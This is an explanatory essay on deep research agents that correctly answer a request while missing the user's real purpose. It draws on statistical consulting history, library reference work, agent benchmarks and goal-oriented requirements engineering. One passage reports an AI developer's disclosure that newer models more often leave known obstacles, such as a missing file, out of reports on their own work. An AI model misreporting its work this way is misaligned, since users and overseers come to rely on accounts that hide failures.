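# When a research assistant answers the question asked and not the one that mattered

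## What it means to answer the wrong question

People often give an AI assistant a research question in a sentence or two, without saying why they are asking. The assistant may then answer the question correctly but miss the problem that prompted it. The risk is greatest with deep research agents, AI systems that plan searches, read sources and write long, cited reports with little supervision, because one early misreading can affect the whole report. Statisticians had a name for this failure in the 1950s, and by the end of the 1960s librarians could explain fairly well how it happens.

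In an invented example, the head teacher of a secondary school asks an assistant whether banning phones raises exam results. The assistant's report compares results in schools with and without bans, explains which studies deserve more trust, gives a cautious estimate of the effect and links each claim to a source that supports it. She can find nothing wrong with the report, but it doesn't help her decide how to answer several parents who have written to her about bullying and about children who come home distressed. Their letters don't mention exams, so her reply would be the same whatever the estimate was.

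The *request* is the words she gave the assistant. The *underlying concern* is the decision, worry or purpose that made her ask, in this case the reply to the parents. Nobody can research a request as it stands, so the assistant must choose an *operationalization*, a concrete, answerable version of the question that specifies a measure, population, comparison and period. For example, it might compare exam grades at sixteen in state schools with and without a ban, three years after the ban began. *Reframing* means proposing that a different question would serve the underlying concern better.

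### Three ways a request can go wrong

The word "ban" could mean that phones stay in a locker all school day, or only that they stay out of sight during lessons. A request is *ambiguous* when its words have more than one meaning. *LHAW* (2026), a paper on incomplete instructions for long tasks, describes an ambiguous request as having several valid interpretations, each leading to a different answer that could still be complete. To resolve the ambiguity, the assistant has to find out which meaning the user intends.

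An *underspecified* request is clearly worded but omits information the assistant needs to choose between readings that call for different answers. The head teacher did not give her pupils' age, the country or the kind of exam. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea precisely. It treats a problem as a set of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and one target to find. The problem is underspecified if the known values allow more than one value for the target. In the paper's guessing-game example, the player knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. Separating all four takes at least three more facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs or has feathers), so the degree of underspecification, written *k*, is 3. The assistant can resolve an underspecified request by obtaining the missing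 facts, or by assuming values for them and telling the user.

Not all writers separate ambiguity from underspecification. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts ambiguous words as one type of underspecification, and the two blur in practice, since both leave several readings open. The distinction is still worth keeping because a reader can spot an ambiguous word in the request itself, but needs some idea of what a fuller request would have contained to notice an omission. Not every omission is a fault. *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with natural language, separates gaps that hide a preference from gaps where the speaker is indifferent, as when someone asks for any reasonable colour scheme.

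A *misframed* request can be clear and complete, but its answer would not help with the underlying concern. It can have a *k* of zero on the scale above, meaning that the facts determine a single answer. Suppose the assistant had asked the head teacher for the age group, the country, the exam and the type of ban, and she had supplied them. The report would have been more precise about exam results but no more useful for her reply to the parents. Her request was underspecified as well as misframed, and these details would have fixed only the underspecification. Only reframing the request would have helped, and that requires some knowledge of why she asked.

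All three differ from factual error, in which a report makes false claims or cites sources that do not support them. Checking the claims against the sources will expose a factual error, but it would find nothing wrong with the head teacher's report. Her case is not unusual. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing details from requests made agents' answers serve the original need less well, while their citations held up.

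### Kimball's error of the third kind

In statistics, rejecting a true hypothesis is an error of the first kind, and keeping a false one is an error of the second kind. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He excluded cases where the consultant also gets the answer wrong, so the term covers only competent work on the wrong problem.

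His first case concerns an engineer studying corrosion who wanted the mean and variance of the particle sizes in a material. The engineer was willing to assume that the sizes followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, but his method could not detect particles below a certain diameter. He showed a busy statistician outside his group nineteen numbers running from 25.6 down to 0.7, described them as a sample of particle sizes, and explained that he could see nothing smaller than 0.7. This looked like a textbook problem to the statistician, because there are methods for estimating the mean and variance of a whole bell curve when one end of it can't be seen. He gave the engineer one of his reprints on truncated normal distributions, and both men left satisfied.

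The engineer began the calculation and arrived at a figure far outside the range of a key table in the reprint. He checked his arithmetic, found no error and reluctantly went back to the statistician, who learned only at this second, longer meeting where the numbers came from. The engineer had used the sedimentation method, mixing the material into a liquid and measuring how the concentration of particles at one level fell as they settled. Larger particles sink faster, and Stokes' law converts the time elapsed into a diameter *d* and the reading into the percentage of particles larger than *d*. The nineteen numbers were therefore diameters fixed by the times of the readings, not the sizes of nineteen particles, and it was the percentages that varied by chance. Such data call for probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages at fixed points. The "truncation" that had seemed to be the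 whole problem now mattered only because it made the estimates less exact.

Kimball remarks that a careful look at the list would have prevented the mistake. Its last ten values fall from 1.6 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a pattern unlikely in ten particles picked at random.

Kimball traces such errors to poor communication and faults both sides. Research workers may think the statistician knows too little about the subject to follow a full explanation, or may not yet have their own ideas in order. They may know a little statistics and believe they can state the question adequately themselves, or they may not want to take up the statistician's time. The statistician fails to learn enough about the problem to advise on it. In the particle-size case, though, Kimball assigns the statistician the greater responsibility, comparing him to a physician who gives arsenic instead of aspirin by mistake.

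Another of his cases looks even more like a typed request to an assistant. A researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal, and the friend named a standard method. When they met later, it emerged that both correlations involved the same third variable, so the correlations were not independent and the method did not apply. Neither man had wanted to spend the time to find out what the other was doing.

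These few anecdotes, most from one consultant's own experience, cannot show how common the error is. Kimball gives a reason to suspect that it is more common than it looks, because people hear about only the errors that get corrected. The engineer came back because a number fell outside a table. The head teacher's report has no such table, and if she had been less clear about what the parents wanted, she might have sent them the exam figures.

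*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) treats the error as a probability, namely the chance that someone has solved one problem when a different one needed solving.

### Why people ask for something other than what they need

It would be easy to conclude that the head teacher was careless. Work on library reference desks suggests that she did something quite ordinary. In 1968 Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped interviews with specialist librarians to describe four levels through which a need for information passes:

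1. The *visceral* need is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. For the head teacher it is the unease she feels as the letters arrive.
2. The *conscious* need is a description in the person's own mind of an ill-defined area of indecision. If she talked to a colleague at this stage she would ramble: the parents are upset, some of it happens on phones, a ban might help or might only look like action.
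3. The *formalized* need is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. Hers might be whether keeping phones out of the school day would reduce bullying and distress among her pupils.
4. The *compromised* need is the question as the person finally puts it to the system, recast to suit what the system can deliver.

Her request is at the fourth level, and it leaves out the bullying, which was still there at the third. She assumes that research on schools is mostly about exam results, and she has heard people argue about phones and grades, so she asks for the research she expects to exist.

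Taylor observed that people who do not know the librarian well tend to open at this fourth level, with a definite request that sometimes names the kind of document they want. A clear request is therefore poor evidence that the person has stated the need. On his account, a skilled librarian works back with the inquirer to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious one, before searching. He treated an inquiry as a description of an area of doubt, still open to negotiation, whereas conventional search treated it as a command. Taylor had no figures for any of this, and he presented the levels as convenient points along a continuum.

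### How a deep research agent settles on a reading

Taylor's librarian can work back from the compromised question to the need behind it because they can talk to the person who asked. A deep research agent also starts with the compromised question, but it proceeds to answer it unless something makes it stop and ask.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model of a research agent, which can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. The agent repeats the first two actions until it has a pool of evidence *D*, then writes the report *r* from that pool and the request *q*, so *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*). The formula has no term for the concern behind the request. The paper also scores a report's completeness against *q*, so a complete answer to a misframed request would count as a success.

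Working systems add structure to this loop, which *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides into four parts. *Query planning* breaks the request into sub-questions. *Information acquisition* runs the searches and filters the results. *Memory management* keeps, updates or drops findings as the work goes on, and *answer generation* turns the remaining findings into a cited report.

Research agents differ in what they do before the first search. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that plan straight from the request, agents that ask questions and then plan, and agents that draft a plan for the user to confirm. One company may offer more than one of these. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the assistant may ask clarifying questions, then proposes a plan that the user can edit, and the user can interrupt the run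 to change its focus. The editable plan and the mid-run changes arrived in February 2026 (MacRumors, 2026). For developers who build on the underlying models, however, OpenAI's guide *Deep research* cautions that the model will not ask for context or fill in missing information, and starts on the input it receives. Google's similar product for developers also starts at once, according to its documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, unless the developer switches on a planning mode in which the user reviews, refines and approves a plan.

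A reading of the question can become fixed at several points along this route. One comes before any research, in systems where an intermediate model rewrites the request. OpenAI describes such a step in ChatGPT. The research model then works from a longer, more detailed prompt, in which any guess made during the rewriting looks like part of the instructions. Planning is probably the most important point. Once "does banning phones raise exam results" has become sub-questions about grades, age groups and study quality, none of them concerns bullying, and the searches are unlikely to cover it. Shi and colleagues note that agents which write all their sub-questions in a single pass cannot correct an earlier decision in light of what they find. Agents that plan step by step can change course, but they will mostly find pages about exam results, because that is what they searched for.

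The wording of the searches narrows the material further, so by the time the agent starts writing, its notes contain only what its earlier choices allowed. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) traces some factual failures to an early wrong candidate that persists through later checks in this way. A misreading of the question could plausibly persist too, and be harder to catch, because each later step is correct for the question as the agent misread it.

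An editable plan gives the user a chance to correct the assistant's interpretation of her request before the assistant commits to it. This should work well for ambiguity, because a head teacher who meant bans during lessons only will notice that the plan covers whole-day bans. She may also spot some omissions in her request if the plan names the wrong country or age group. The plan protects her much less against a misframed request. If it lists studies of exam results, differences between age groups and the quality of the evidence, it is a good plan for the question she typed, and she would very likely approve it.

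## How often research agents do this, and how it shows

The head teacher is an invented example. The main tests of research agents measure how an agent handles a request that lacks a detail or fits several answers, which is a related problem, but they do not count how many real requests are like hers. The most useful test for long reports is UNDERSPEC-DR, a framework Wen and colleagues published in October 2026. It compares an agent's reports on the same question with and without the question's details, and tracks the searches behind them.

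### What researchers leave out at first

To find out what real requests lack, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science. The three asked DR Tulu, an open research agent with a public demo, questions from their own work. If a report fell short of their expectations, they rewrote the question and tried again until they were satisfied. The demo did not accept follow-up messages, so they had to put the whole request in each new version, which makes the first and last versions easy to compare.

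The logs yielded 203 such pairs. In 176 of them (87%), the last version added information missing from the first. Two of the authors sorted these additions into scope (the period, place, population or field), precise terminology, and preferences (such as the criteria for a comparison or the form of the answer). Scope was missing from 45% of the 176 first versions, precise terminology from 37%, and preferences from 33%. About a fifth lacked more than one kind.

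The 87% describes requests that had already failed, because the researchers shared a chat only when the first report had disappointed them. The logs leave out requests that worked the first time, so the share of all requests that are underspecified is unknown. Some of the added detail may also have come from the disappointing report, since a reader can learn the right technical term from a report that doesn't answer their question.

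### What a missing detail costs

Wen and colleagues then took questions from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to remove details from them. This produced 477 versions without the scope, 409 with technical terms replaced by vaguer everyday words, 150 without the stated preferences, and 886 with every removable detail taken out. The groups differ in size because not every question had every kind of detail.

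To check whether such rewrites resemble what people really type, the team stripped the three researchers' final queries in the same way and asked another model, GPT-4o, to tell each result from the researcher's own first attempt. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, little better than guessing. GPT-4o is an old model, so this is modest evidence that the rewrites are realistic, but two of the authors also read all the benchmark rewrites and corrected the awkward ones.

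Three agents answered both the complete and the stripped questions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch run on fairly small models trained specifically for deep research. The third agent was GPT-5.4, a general model, using DR Tulu's search tools. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every report against criteria written for the complete question, so the scores measure how well each report met the original need, including details missing from the stripped question.

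One question was about the benefits and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that slows bleeding, for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Given the whole question, DR Tulu wrote about tonsil patients and scored 0.83. When the question didn't mention tonsil surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell to 0.42.

The average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

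| Benchmark | Agent | Complete request | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms blurred | Everything removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
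| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Removing all the details lowered each agent's score by between about a quarter and two-thirds. Removing scope alone caused a statistically significant drop in seven of the nine rows, as did blurring the terms. Removing preferences did so in only four, and the drops were mostly small. Each single-omission column covers only questions that contained the omitted detail, so subtracting across a row gives only a rough estimate of the loss. The significance tests compare matched pairs of reports.

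Some omissions did no harm. A question about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis lost the words about severity, but DR Tulu still scored full marks because its report discussed severe disease anyway. In another case, "sodium hydroxide" became "a base" and "zeolite" became "a mineral adsorbent", yet the report still discussed both substances and scored higher than before. A detail seems to matter most when the literature covers another subject that the report could discuss instead, as the research on tranexamic acid does.

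Some of these losses are not the agents' fault. Nothing in a question about inhaled tranexamic acid and bleeding suggests tonsils, and a human expert who could not ask for clarification would lose marks too. The scores are better read as a measure of how much the missing detail worsens the answer, which affects the user whoever is at fault. The last column is also a severe test, because the instruction was to remove all the important details.

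Wen and colleagues also argue that agents with stronger training in deep research depend more on a complete request. On ResearchQA, Tongyi DeepResearch lost more points than GPT-5.4, but it started from a higher score, and the proportional drops were close (60% and 65%). On ScholarQA-Bench, the agent that scored highest on complete requests lost the least, so these results do not settle the question.

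UNDERSPEC-DR's scoring treats the complete request as what the user needs, so a thorough report on exam results would earn full marks here too. The test therefore measures the effect of missing details but not the effect of misframed requests, where the damage could be larger or smaller.

### Why the citations give no warning

Wen and colleagues found that citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, barely changed while the scores fell. For DR Tulu it was 50.5% on complete requests and 50.9% on requests with all the details removed. For GPT-5.4 with tools it went from 70.9% to 68.8%. Neither change was statistically significant, nor was the change from leaving out any single detail. When the details were missing, DR Tulu also cited slightly more of what it had retrieved.

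These figures cover only two agents and two benchmarks, because Tongyi DeepResearch does not put explicit citations in its reports and ResearchQA does not support this check. A small decline could have gone unnoticed. But the same agents lost between a quarter and almost half of their rubric scores on these benchmarks, and their citation figures showed no decline of that size.

A citation check tests whether a source supports a sentence, without considering the user's request. A study of patients coughing up blood supports a sentence about such patients, even if the user wanted to know about tonsils.

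### What changes in the searches

The search logs are more revealing than the references. Wen and colleagues classified each step from one search to the next as narrowing (from "apple" to "green apple nutritional value"), broadening, repeating, or moving sideways to another aspect of the topic ("green apple recipes"). When requests had lost all their details, all three agents narrowed less often and moved sideways more, and their last search was further in meaning from their first.

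The team then traced the words of each search to where they first appeared: the request, an earlier search, or a document the agent had retrieved. They attributed words found in none of these to the model's prior knowledge from training. When the request lacked details, the share of words from the request fell, and the share from prior knowledge rose in most comparisons. The share from the request fell partly because a shorter request has fewer words to reuse.

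The rise is more interesting, because the agents could also have taken words from the pages they were reading. With everything removed, they retrieved more pages they had not seen before but did not take more of their new search terms from those pages. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch took fewer. Reading more widely did not make up for the missing detail, and the agents fell back on what their training made likely.

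Suppose the head teacher had asked only whether phone bans "work". The agent would have had to decide what "work" meant, and it might well have searched for "academic achievement" before opening any pages.

### When an agent notices the gap

Some agents showed signs of noticing that a request was incomplete. Wen and colleagues used a model to sort the runs into three groups. In *Ask* runs, the agent asked the user a question instead of answering. In *Assume* runs, it acknowledged the gap, said how it would interpret the request and carried on. In *Unaware* runs, it answered with no sign of having noticed the gap. The model's labels closely matched human labels on a sample of 192 responses.

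Unaware runs were the largest group almost everywhere. Even with everything removed, they made up 73% to 93% of runs on ResearchQA and ScholarQA-Bench. On DeepResearch Bench the agents declared assumptions more often, and DR Tulu did so in 51% of runs. The agents rarely asked the user questions. With everything removed, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs and the other two agents in 2% or fewer. When scope was missing, which was the most common gap in the researchers' own logs, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs on any benchmark.

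The setting partly explains this. The agents' instructions did not mention that a request might be incomplete. The team also left out closed commercial systems because it needed to see every search. Some of those systems ask questions or show a plan before they start, so the rates for a product like ChatGPT could be quite different.

In three of the four conditions, scores fell further below those for complete requests when the agent declared an assumption (Assume runs) than when it noticed no gap (Unaware runs). This doesn't show that declaring an assumption makes a report worse, because agents are more likely to comment on glaring gaps, and requests with glaring gaps are harder to answer well whatever the agent does. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that when the agent noticed nothing, the omission may have been mild enough for it to guess correctly.

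A fair comparison would give the same stripped requests to the same agent twice, once with an instruction to state how it interprets them and once without. The rubric scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can see it and object.

### Ambiguity that appears halfway through

In UNDERSPEC-DR, the gap is in the request from the start. A question can also seem clear until the research is under way. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark for this problem. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, and an agent can reach each answer only through a chain of intermediate steps.

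The builders began with clear questions and made one to three links in each chain vaguer. One question originally identified a video game by the bronze prize it had won at a particular awards event. They changed this to "won an award", which fits two games by the same company. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find its publisher and continue down the chain, with no sign that anything has gone wrong. In another question, they removed a city's nickname and left only a northern city with one of the "top three" beer festivals. That could be Munich or Harbin, depending on whether the list covers the world or China.

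At each step the agent can search, answer or ask a question. Its questions go to a simulated user, a language model that has the missing clue and reveals it when a question targets it. InteractComp, an earlier benchmark from October 2025, pioneered this kind of interactive test for search agents. According to Tao and colleagues, it focused on ambiguity in the opening request, and its simulated user could give only binary answers, whereas real people describe what they remember.

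When eleven models were given no hint that the questions might be ambiguous, the best, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, got 43.1% of the final answers right, and the weakest got 12.3%. Five of the models also answered unambiguous questions and scored 27 to 40 percentage points higher on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, scored 40.8% on the ambiguous questions and 81.0% on the unambiguous ones, so it had most of the research skill it needed.

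Telling the models to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary raised the average score from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten models with usable results. They became much better at spotting the loosened links, but this did not always lead to more correct final answers. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed more of the intermediate steps but got slightly fewer final answers right.

Tao and colleagues also examined 146 loosened links that nine of the models all reached. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the user at about 60% of them and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro at just under half. The other seven models asked at fewer than a third and guessed at the rest. On average, models were right 56.5% of the time when they guessed after three searches or fewer, 51.9% when they guessed after more than three, and 93.4% when they searched and then asked.

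The last figure makes asking look more effective than it may be in practice, because the builders made sure that a single clue would settle every loosened link, and the simulated user always had that clue ready. Real users may not. The gap between short and long searches is small, and it could arise only because agents search longer on harder links. Still, searching longer clearly did not make up for guessing. An agent can find full details of both games on the web, but only the user knows which one the question is about.

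The models were best at noticing false statements in a question, such as an invented nickname for the Netherlands, because searches tended to conflict with them or return nothing. They did worse when several games or several rankings fitted the description, because every reading led to sensible results. A misframed request is probably even harder to notice, since nothing in the studies of phone bans and exam results would prompt an agent to wonder about the parents' letters.

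### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

An agent that answers without comment may have missed the ambiguity, or it may have been able to identify it and answered anyway. The Unaware label can't distinguish these cases because it depends on visible signs. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested them separately by giving ten models 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of which were labeled ambiguous in the dataset. A typical example is "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

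When Su and Cardie asked the models directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the same models were given questions to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages.

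The word "Knowing" in the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from being quick to find ambiguity once someone had raised the idea. GPT-4, by contrast, flagged only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. The study also tested old models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on trivia questions. The newer models in DiscoBench had an explicit option to ask, and they asked far more often.

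The effect of the passages still deserves attention because a deep research agent collects passages throughout its run. If the effect carries over, an agent becomes less likely to ask as it gathers more evidence. Su and Cardie suspect that the passages act as a cue that the question is answerable. They attribute the general habit to training, which rewards answers that human raters find helpful and gives models little incentive to express doubt.

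In a related failure, more recent models tend to leave out problems when they report on their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two tests. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The company's safety report, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, similarly describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

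This failure differs from misreading a request, but it can produce the same kind of report. If the head teacher had attached the parents' letters and the file had not opened, an agent that told her would have given her a chance to paste them in. Without that warning, she would have received a polished report on exam results and reasonably assumed that it took the letters into account.

More capable models still seem to have the underlying difficulty. Later in November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and neither UNDERSPEC-DR nor DiscoBench included the model.

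### Signs a reader can look for

Wen and colleagues suggest two possible signs of missing information in a search log: many search terms come from the model's prior knowledge, and few come from the pages it has read. Their evidence is averages over many runs, and they did not test whether either sign can flag a problem in a single report. The other signs below are inferences from the cases in this section, so each is a reason to look again, not proof that the agent misread the request.

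- The main evidence concerns a different group, place or condition from the one the user had in mind, as when the report on tonsil patients turned to bleeding in the lungs.
- The report treats neighbouring subjects side by side. When the name of one species became "a fungus", DR Tulu discussed several fungi that trap worms and then fungal fruiting bodies, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.
- The report declares an assumption. This is the sentence to check first, since everything after it may depend on it.
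- A file or condition that the user supplied never comes up.
- The searches hop between aspects of the topic instead of narrowing, or rely on key terms that appear neither in the request nor in any page the agent had opened.
- The log shows repeated searches that turn up several candidates, and the report then settles on one without explaining why.
- The words the user would choose to explain *why* she asked are missing from both the report and the log. This may be the only sign the head teacher would get. Her log could show orderly searches about exam grades, each narrower than the last, with no mention of bullying.

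## Finding the purpose behind a request

A reader can sometimes tell from a report and its search log that an assistant missed the user's purpose, but not what that purpose was. Software developers have faced the same difficulty for decades. A client asks for a feature, such as a monthly list of unpaid bills, when she wants an outcome, such as customers paying on time. The developers can build exactly what she ordered and leave her no better off. The discipline of *requirements engineering* tries to prevent this by working out what a system is for and therefore what it must do.

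Easterbrook (2004) writes in *What are requirements?* that because people are natural problem solvers, clients who are asked what they need often describe how they think the new system should work. The head teacher did much the same when she asked about one possible solution (a ban) and one way of judging it (exam results).

A specific request is not always a mistake, though. Easterbrook's example is a customer who insists on software written in Java because the customer's own staff will maintain it and know only Java. The request would look like needless interference to anyone who didn't know that. Similarly, if the school's governors had told the head teacher to report on phones and exam results, her question would have been the right one.

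### Asking why, how and how else

Requirements engineers use the word *goal* for anything a system should achieve, where the system includes people as well as software. In a railway, goals range from serving more passengers to delivering an acceleration command on time. Clients seldom state all their goals. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001) describes an obvious but effective way to find the rest, which is to keep asking questions about the goals already identified. Asking *why* helps find a more general goal, and asking *how* helps find more concrete ones. Yu and Mylopoulos, in *Why Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, add *how else*, which helps find alternatives. They argue that clients who can see the alternatives are less likely to commit too early to one technical solution.

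Van Lamsweerde tried this on a plan for controlling trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. One goal in the plan was that no train should enter a closed gate on the track. Asking why produced the more general goal of keeping trains off any switch set in the wrong position. That goal also required the gate to be closed whenever the switch was wrong. Otherwise, every train could stop at every closed gate and still run onto a badly set switch. Someone asking only about the original goal could easily have missed this requirement.

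The results form a tree with two kinds of branching. In an *AND* refinement, the subgoals achieve the parent goal only together, as with the two conditions on the gate. In an *OR* refinement, any one alternative is enough. For example, a railway might serve more passengers by laying new track or by running its trains closer together.

The tree also allows two checks. A set of requirements is *complete* if meeting all of them would achieve every goal, given the facts about the setting. A single requirement is *pertinent* if at least one goal depends on it. Checking for pertinence is more useful for catching a misframed request.

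Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their inventors' own projects. Regev and Wegmann, in *Regulation, the Invisible Part of the Goal Oriented Requirements Engineering Iceberg* (2011), note that goal methods developed in research have had less influence on practice, although practitioners have devised similar ones. Asking why takes little effort, so it needs less evidence to justify it than a full formal model would.

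### What the findings have to be enough for

In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published a condition that tells engineers when they have finished working out the requirements. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes it as

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

*R* is the requirement, or what the customer wants to be true in the world. *K* is domain knowledge, the facts that hold whatever the software does. *S* is the specification of how the software must behave. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone can deduce *R* from *K* and *S* alone. The three must also be consistent, since a contradiction would entail any requirement.

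*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the software can only switch the motor and read sensors. Domain knowledge connects the two. As the car rises, the sensor for a floor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below it, and after the motor stops the car travels another 8 inches. If the specification is to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The same software would fail in a lift that coasted for two feet.

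Correct work can therefore fail because of a false belief about the setting. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives the example of an Airbus A320 that had a serious incident while landing in Warsaw on a rainy day. The braking logic may have relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn exactly when it is moving along the runway, which is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning.

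For research, the findings *F* take the place of the specification, and the decision *D* takes the place of the requirement. The findings, together with what is known of the situation, must be enough to settle the decision:

*K*, *F* ⊢ *D*.

The head teacher knows that the letters are about bullying and distress. An estimate of how bans affect exam results would not help her decide how to answer them. She would have a good case for a ban if she knew that bans had reduced bullying in similar schools, that most of the bullying in the letters happened on phones during the school day, and that her staff could enforce one. But if the cruel messages arrive in the evening, a ban could be pointless even if bans reduced bullying in similar schools.

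Some of what the head teacher needs to know isn't in any published study. Jackson describes a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lifts can't detect who pressed which button, so no software could do this, and the customer would have to change the equipment. Similarly, the head teacher can't learn from the literature when her own pupils are being bullied, so a useful report would recommend that she find out.

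The analogy is weaker than the matching formulas suggest. Engineers write the specification and then build a machine to meet it, whereas researchers choose the question but not the answer. A good research question should therefore help with the decision whatever the answer is. Research also rarely *entails* anything; it makes one option look better, with some uncertainty. Van Lamsweerde concedes that even in engineering these arguments become much more complicated when a requirement only has to hold in a certain percentage of cases.

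*Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps* (2011) points out that Zave and Jackson's condition also doesn't rank the solutions that satisfy it. If a ban and an anti-bullying programme would both work, the head teacher still has to weigh cost, fairness and staff time. Her aims may change as she reads. Easterbrook observes that users who see an early prototype usually think of new things they want, and an early finding could have the same effect on her.

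### The head teacher's goal tree

Suppose the assistant could ask the head teacher why she wants to know about exam results. She would explain that she is considering a ban and assumed the research measured exam results. She is considering a ban because she has to tell the parents what the school will do, and they want it to act because their children are being bullied and come home distressed.

*Where do Goals Come from* (Regev and Wegmann, 2005) lists another way to find the goal, which is to negate the problems people complain about. The letters describe bullying and distress, so the goal is less of both. Asking how, and how else, to achieve that goal leads to narrower questions that someone could research (in italics).

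- **Purpose:** fewer pupils are bullied, and fewer go home distressed.
  - **Decision:** what to tell the parents the school will do. A good decision needs all three of the following (AND).
    - The head teacher knows what is happening: when and where the bullying takes place, and how much of it involves phones. She can learn this from school records, pupils and parents.
    - She chooses a response that is likely to help. Any one of these might be enough (OR).
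      - Restrict phones. *Do phone bans reduce bullying or distress among pupils of this age?*
      - Run an anti-bullying programme. *Which school programmes reduce bullying, including bullying online?*
      - Improve reporting and follow-up. *What makes pupils willing to report bullying, and which responses from staff stop it happening again?*
    - The school can carry out the response. *What has made such measures hard for other schools to enforce or keep going?*

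Exam results don't appear in this tree. They could enter it as a possible side effect of a ban if someone whose view mattered to the decision raised them, but nobody has. The original request therefore fails the test of pertinence. Replacing "exam results" with "bullying" in her request would give the first italic question. The next two come only from asking "how else?", because neither is about phones.

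Some goals have no clear test of success. The head teacher wants the parents to feel that the school has listened, but there is no conclusive way to measure whether they do. Van Lamsweerde calls these *soft goals* and finds them especially useful for comparing alternatives. A programme that starts next year might reduce bullying more than a ban that starts on Monday, but do less to reassure parents now. She might therefore announce an immediate step while she looks into a longer-term one.

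This tree depends on the answers she gave. A head teacher whose school had just had a bad year of exams could type the same request, and in her tree the original question would belong near the top. An assistant that can't ask has to guess the upper half of the tree, and the request alone provides little evidence for it. Even with the right tree, each italic question needs a measure, a comparison and a time period before anyone can answer it.

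### When to stop asking why

Every purpose serves some further purpose, so an engineer could keep asking why forever. Regev and Wegmann's 2011 paper reproduces Zave and Jackson's example of a computer-controlled turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, meant to keep out people who haven't paid. If the engineers ask why, the answer is presumably profit, in which case they might consider cutting costs, or closing the zoo and selling the land. If they ask why the owner wants profit, the answer may be happiness, which religion might serve better than a turnstile.

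Zave and Jackson's remedy is to give the engineers a subject matter along with the goal. In this case the subject matter is the zoo entrance, including its visitors, its coins and the act of going in, and only solutions within that area count. Van Lamsweerde's related rule is that the people and devices in the system must be able to achieve the highest goal in the tree together, without outside help.

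Both rules carry over to research. The head teacher, her staff, the pupils and their parents can together reduce bullying, but they can't by themselves give every child a happy life. A practical version would be to ask "why" until reaching the decision, ask once more to find out what the decision is for, and stop once another "why" would no longer add or remove any option. The answer "so that children are happy" doesn't help her choose between a ban and a reporting scheme.

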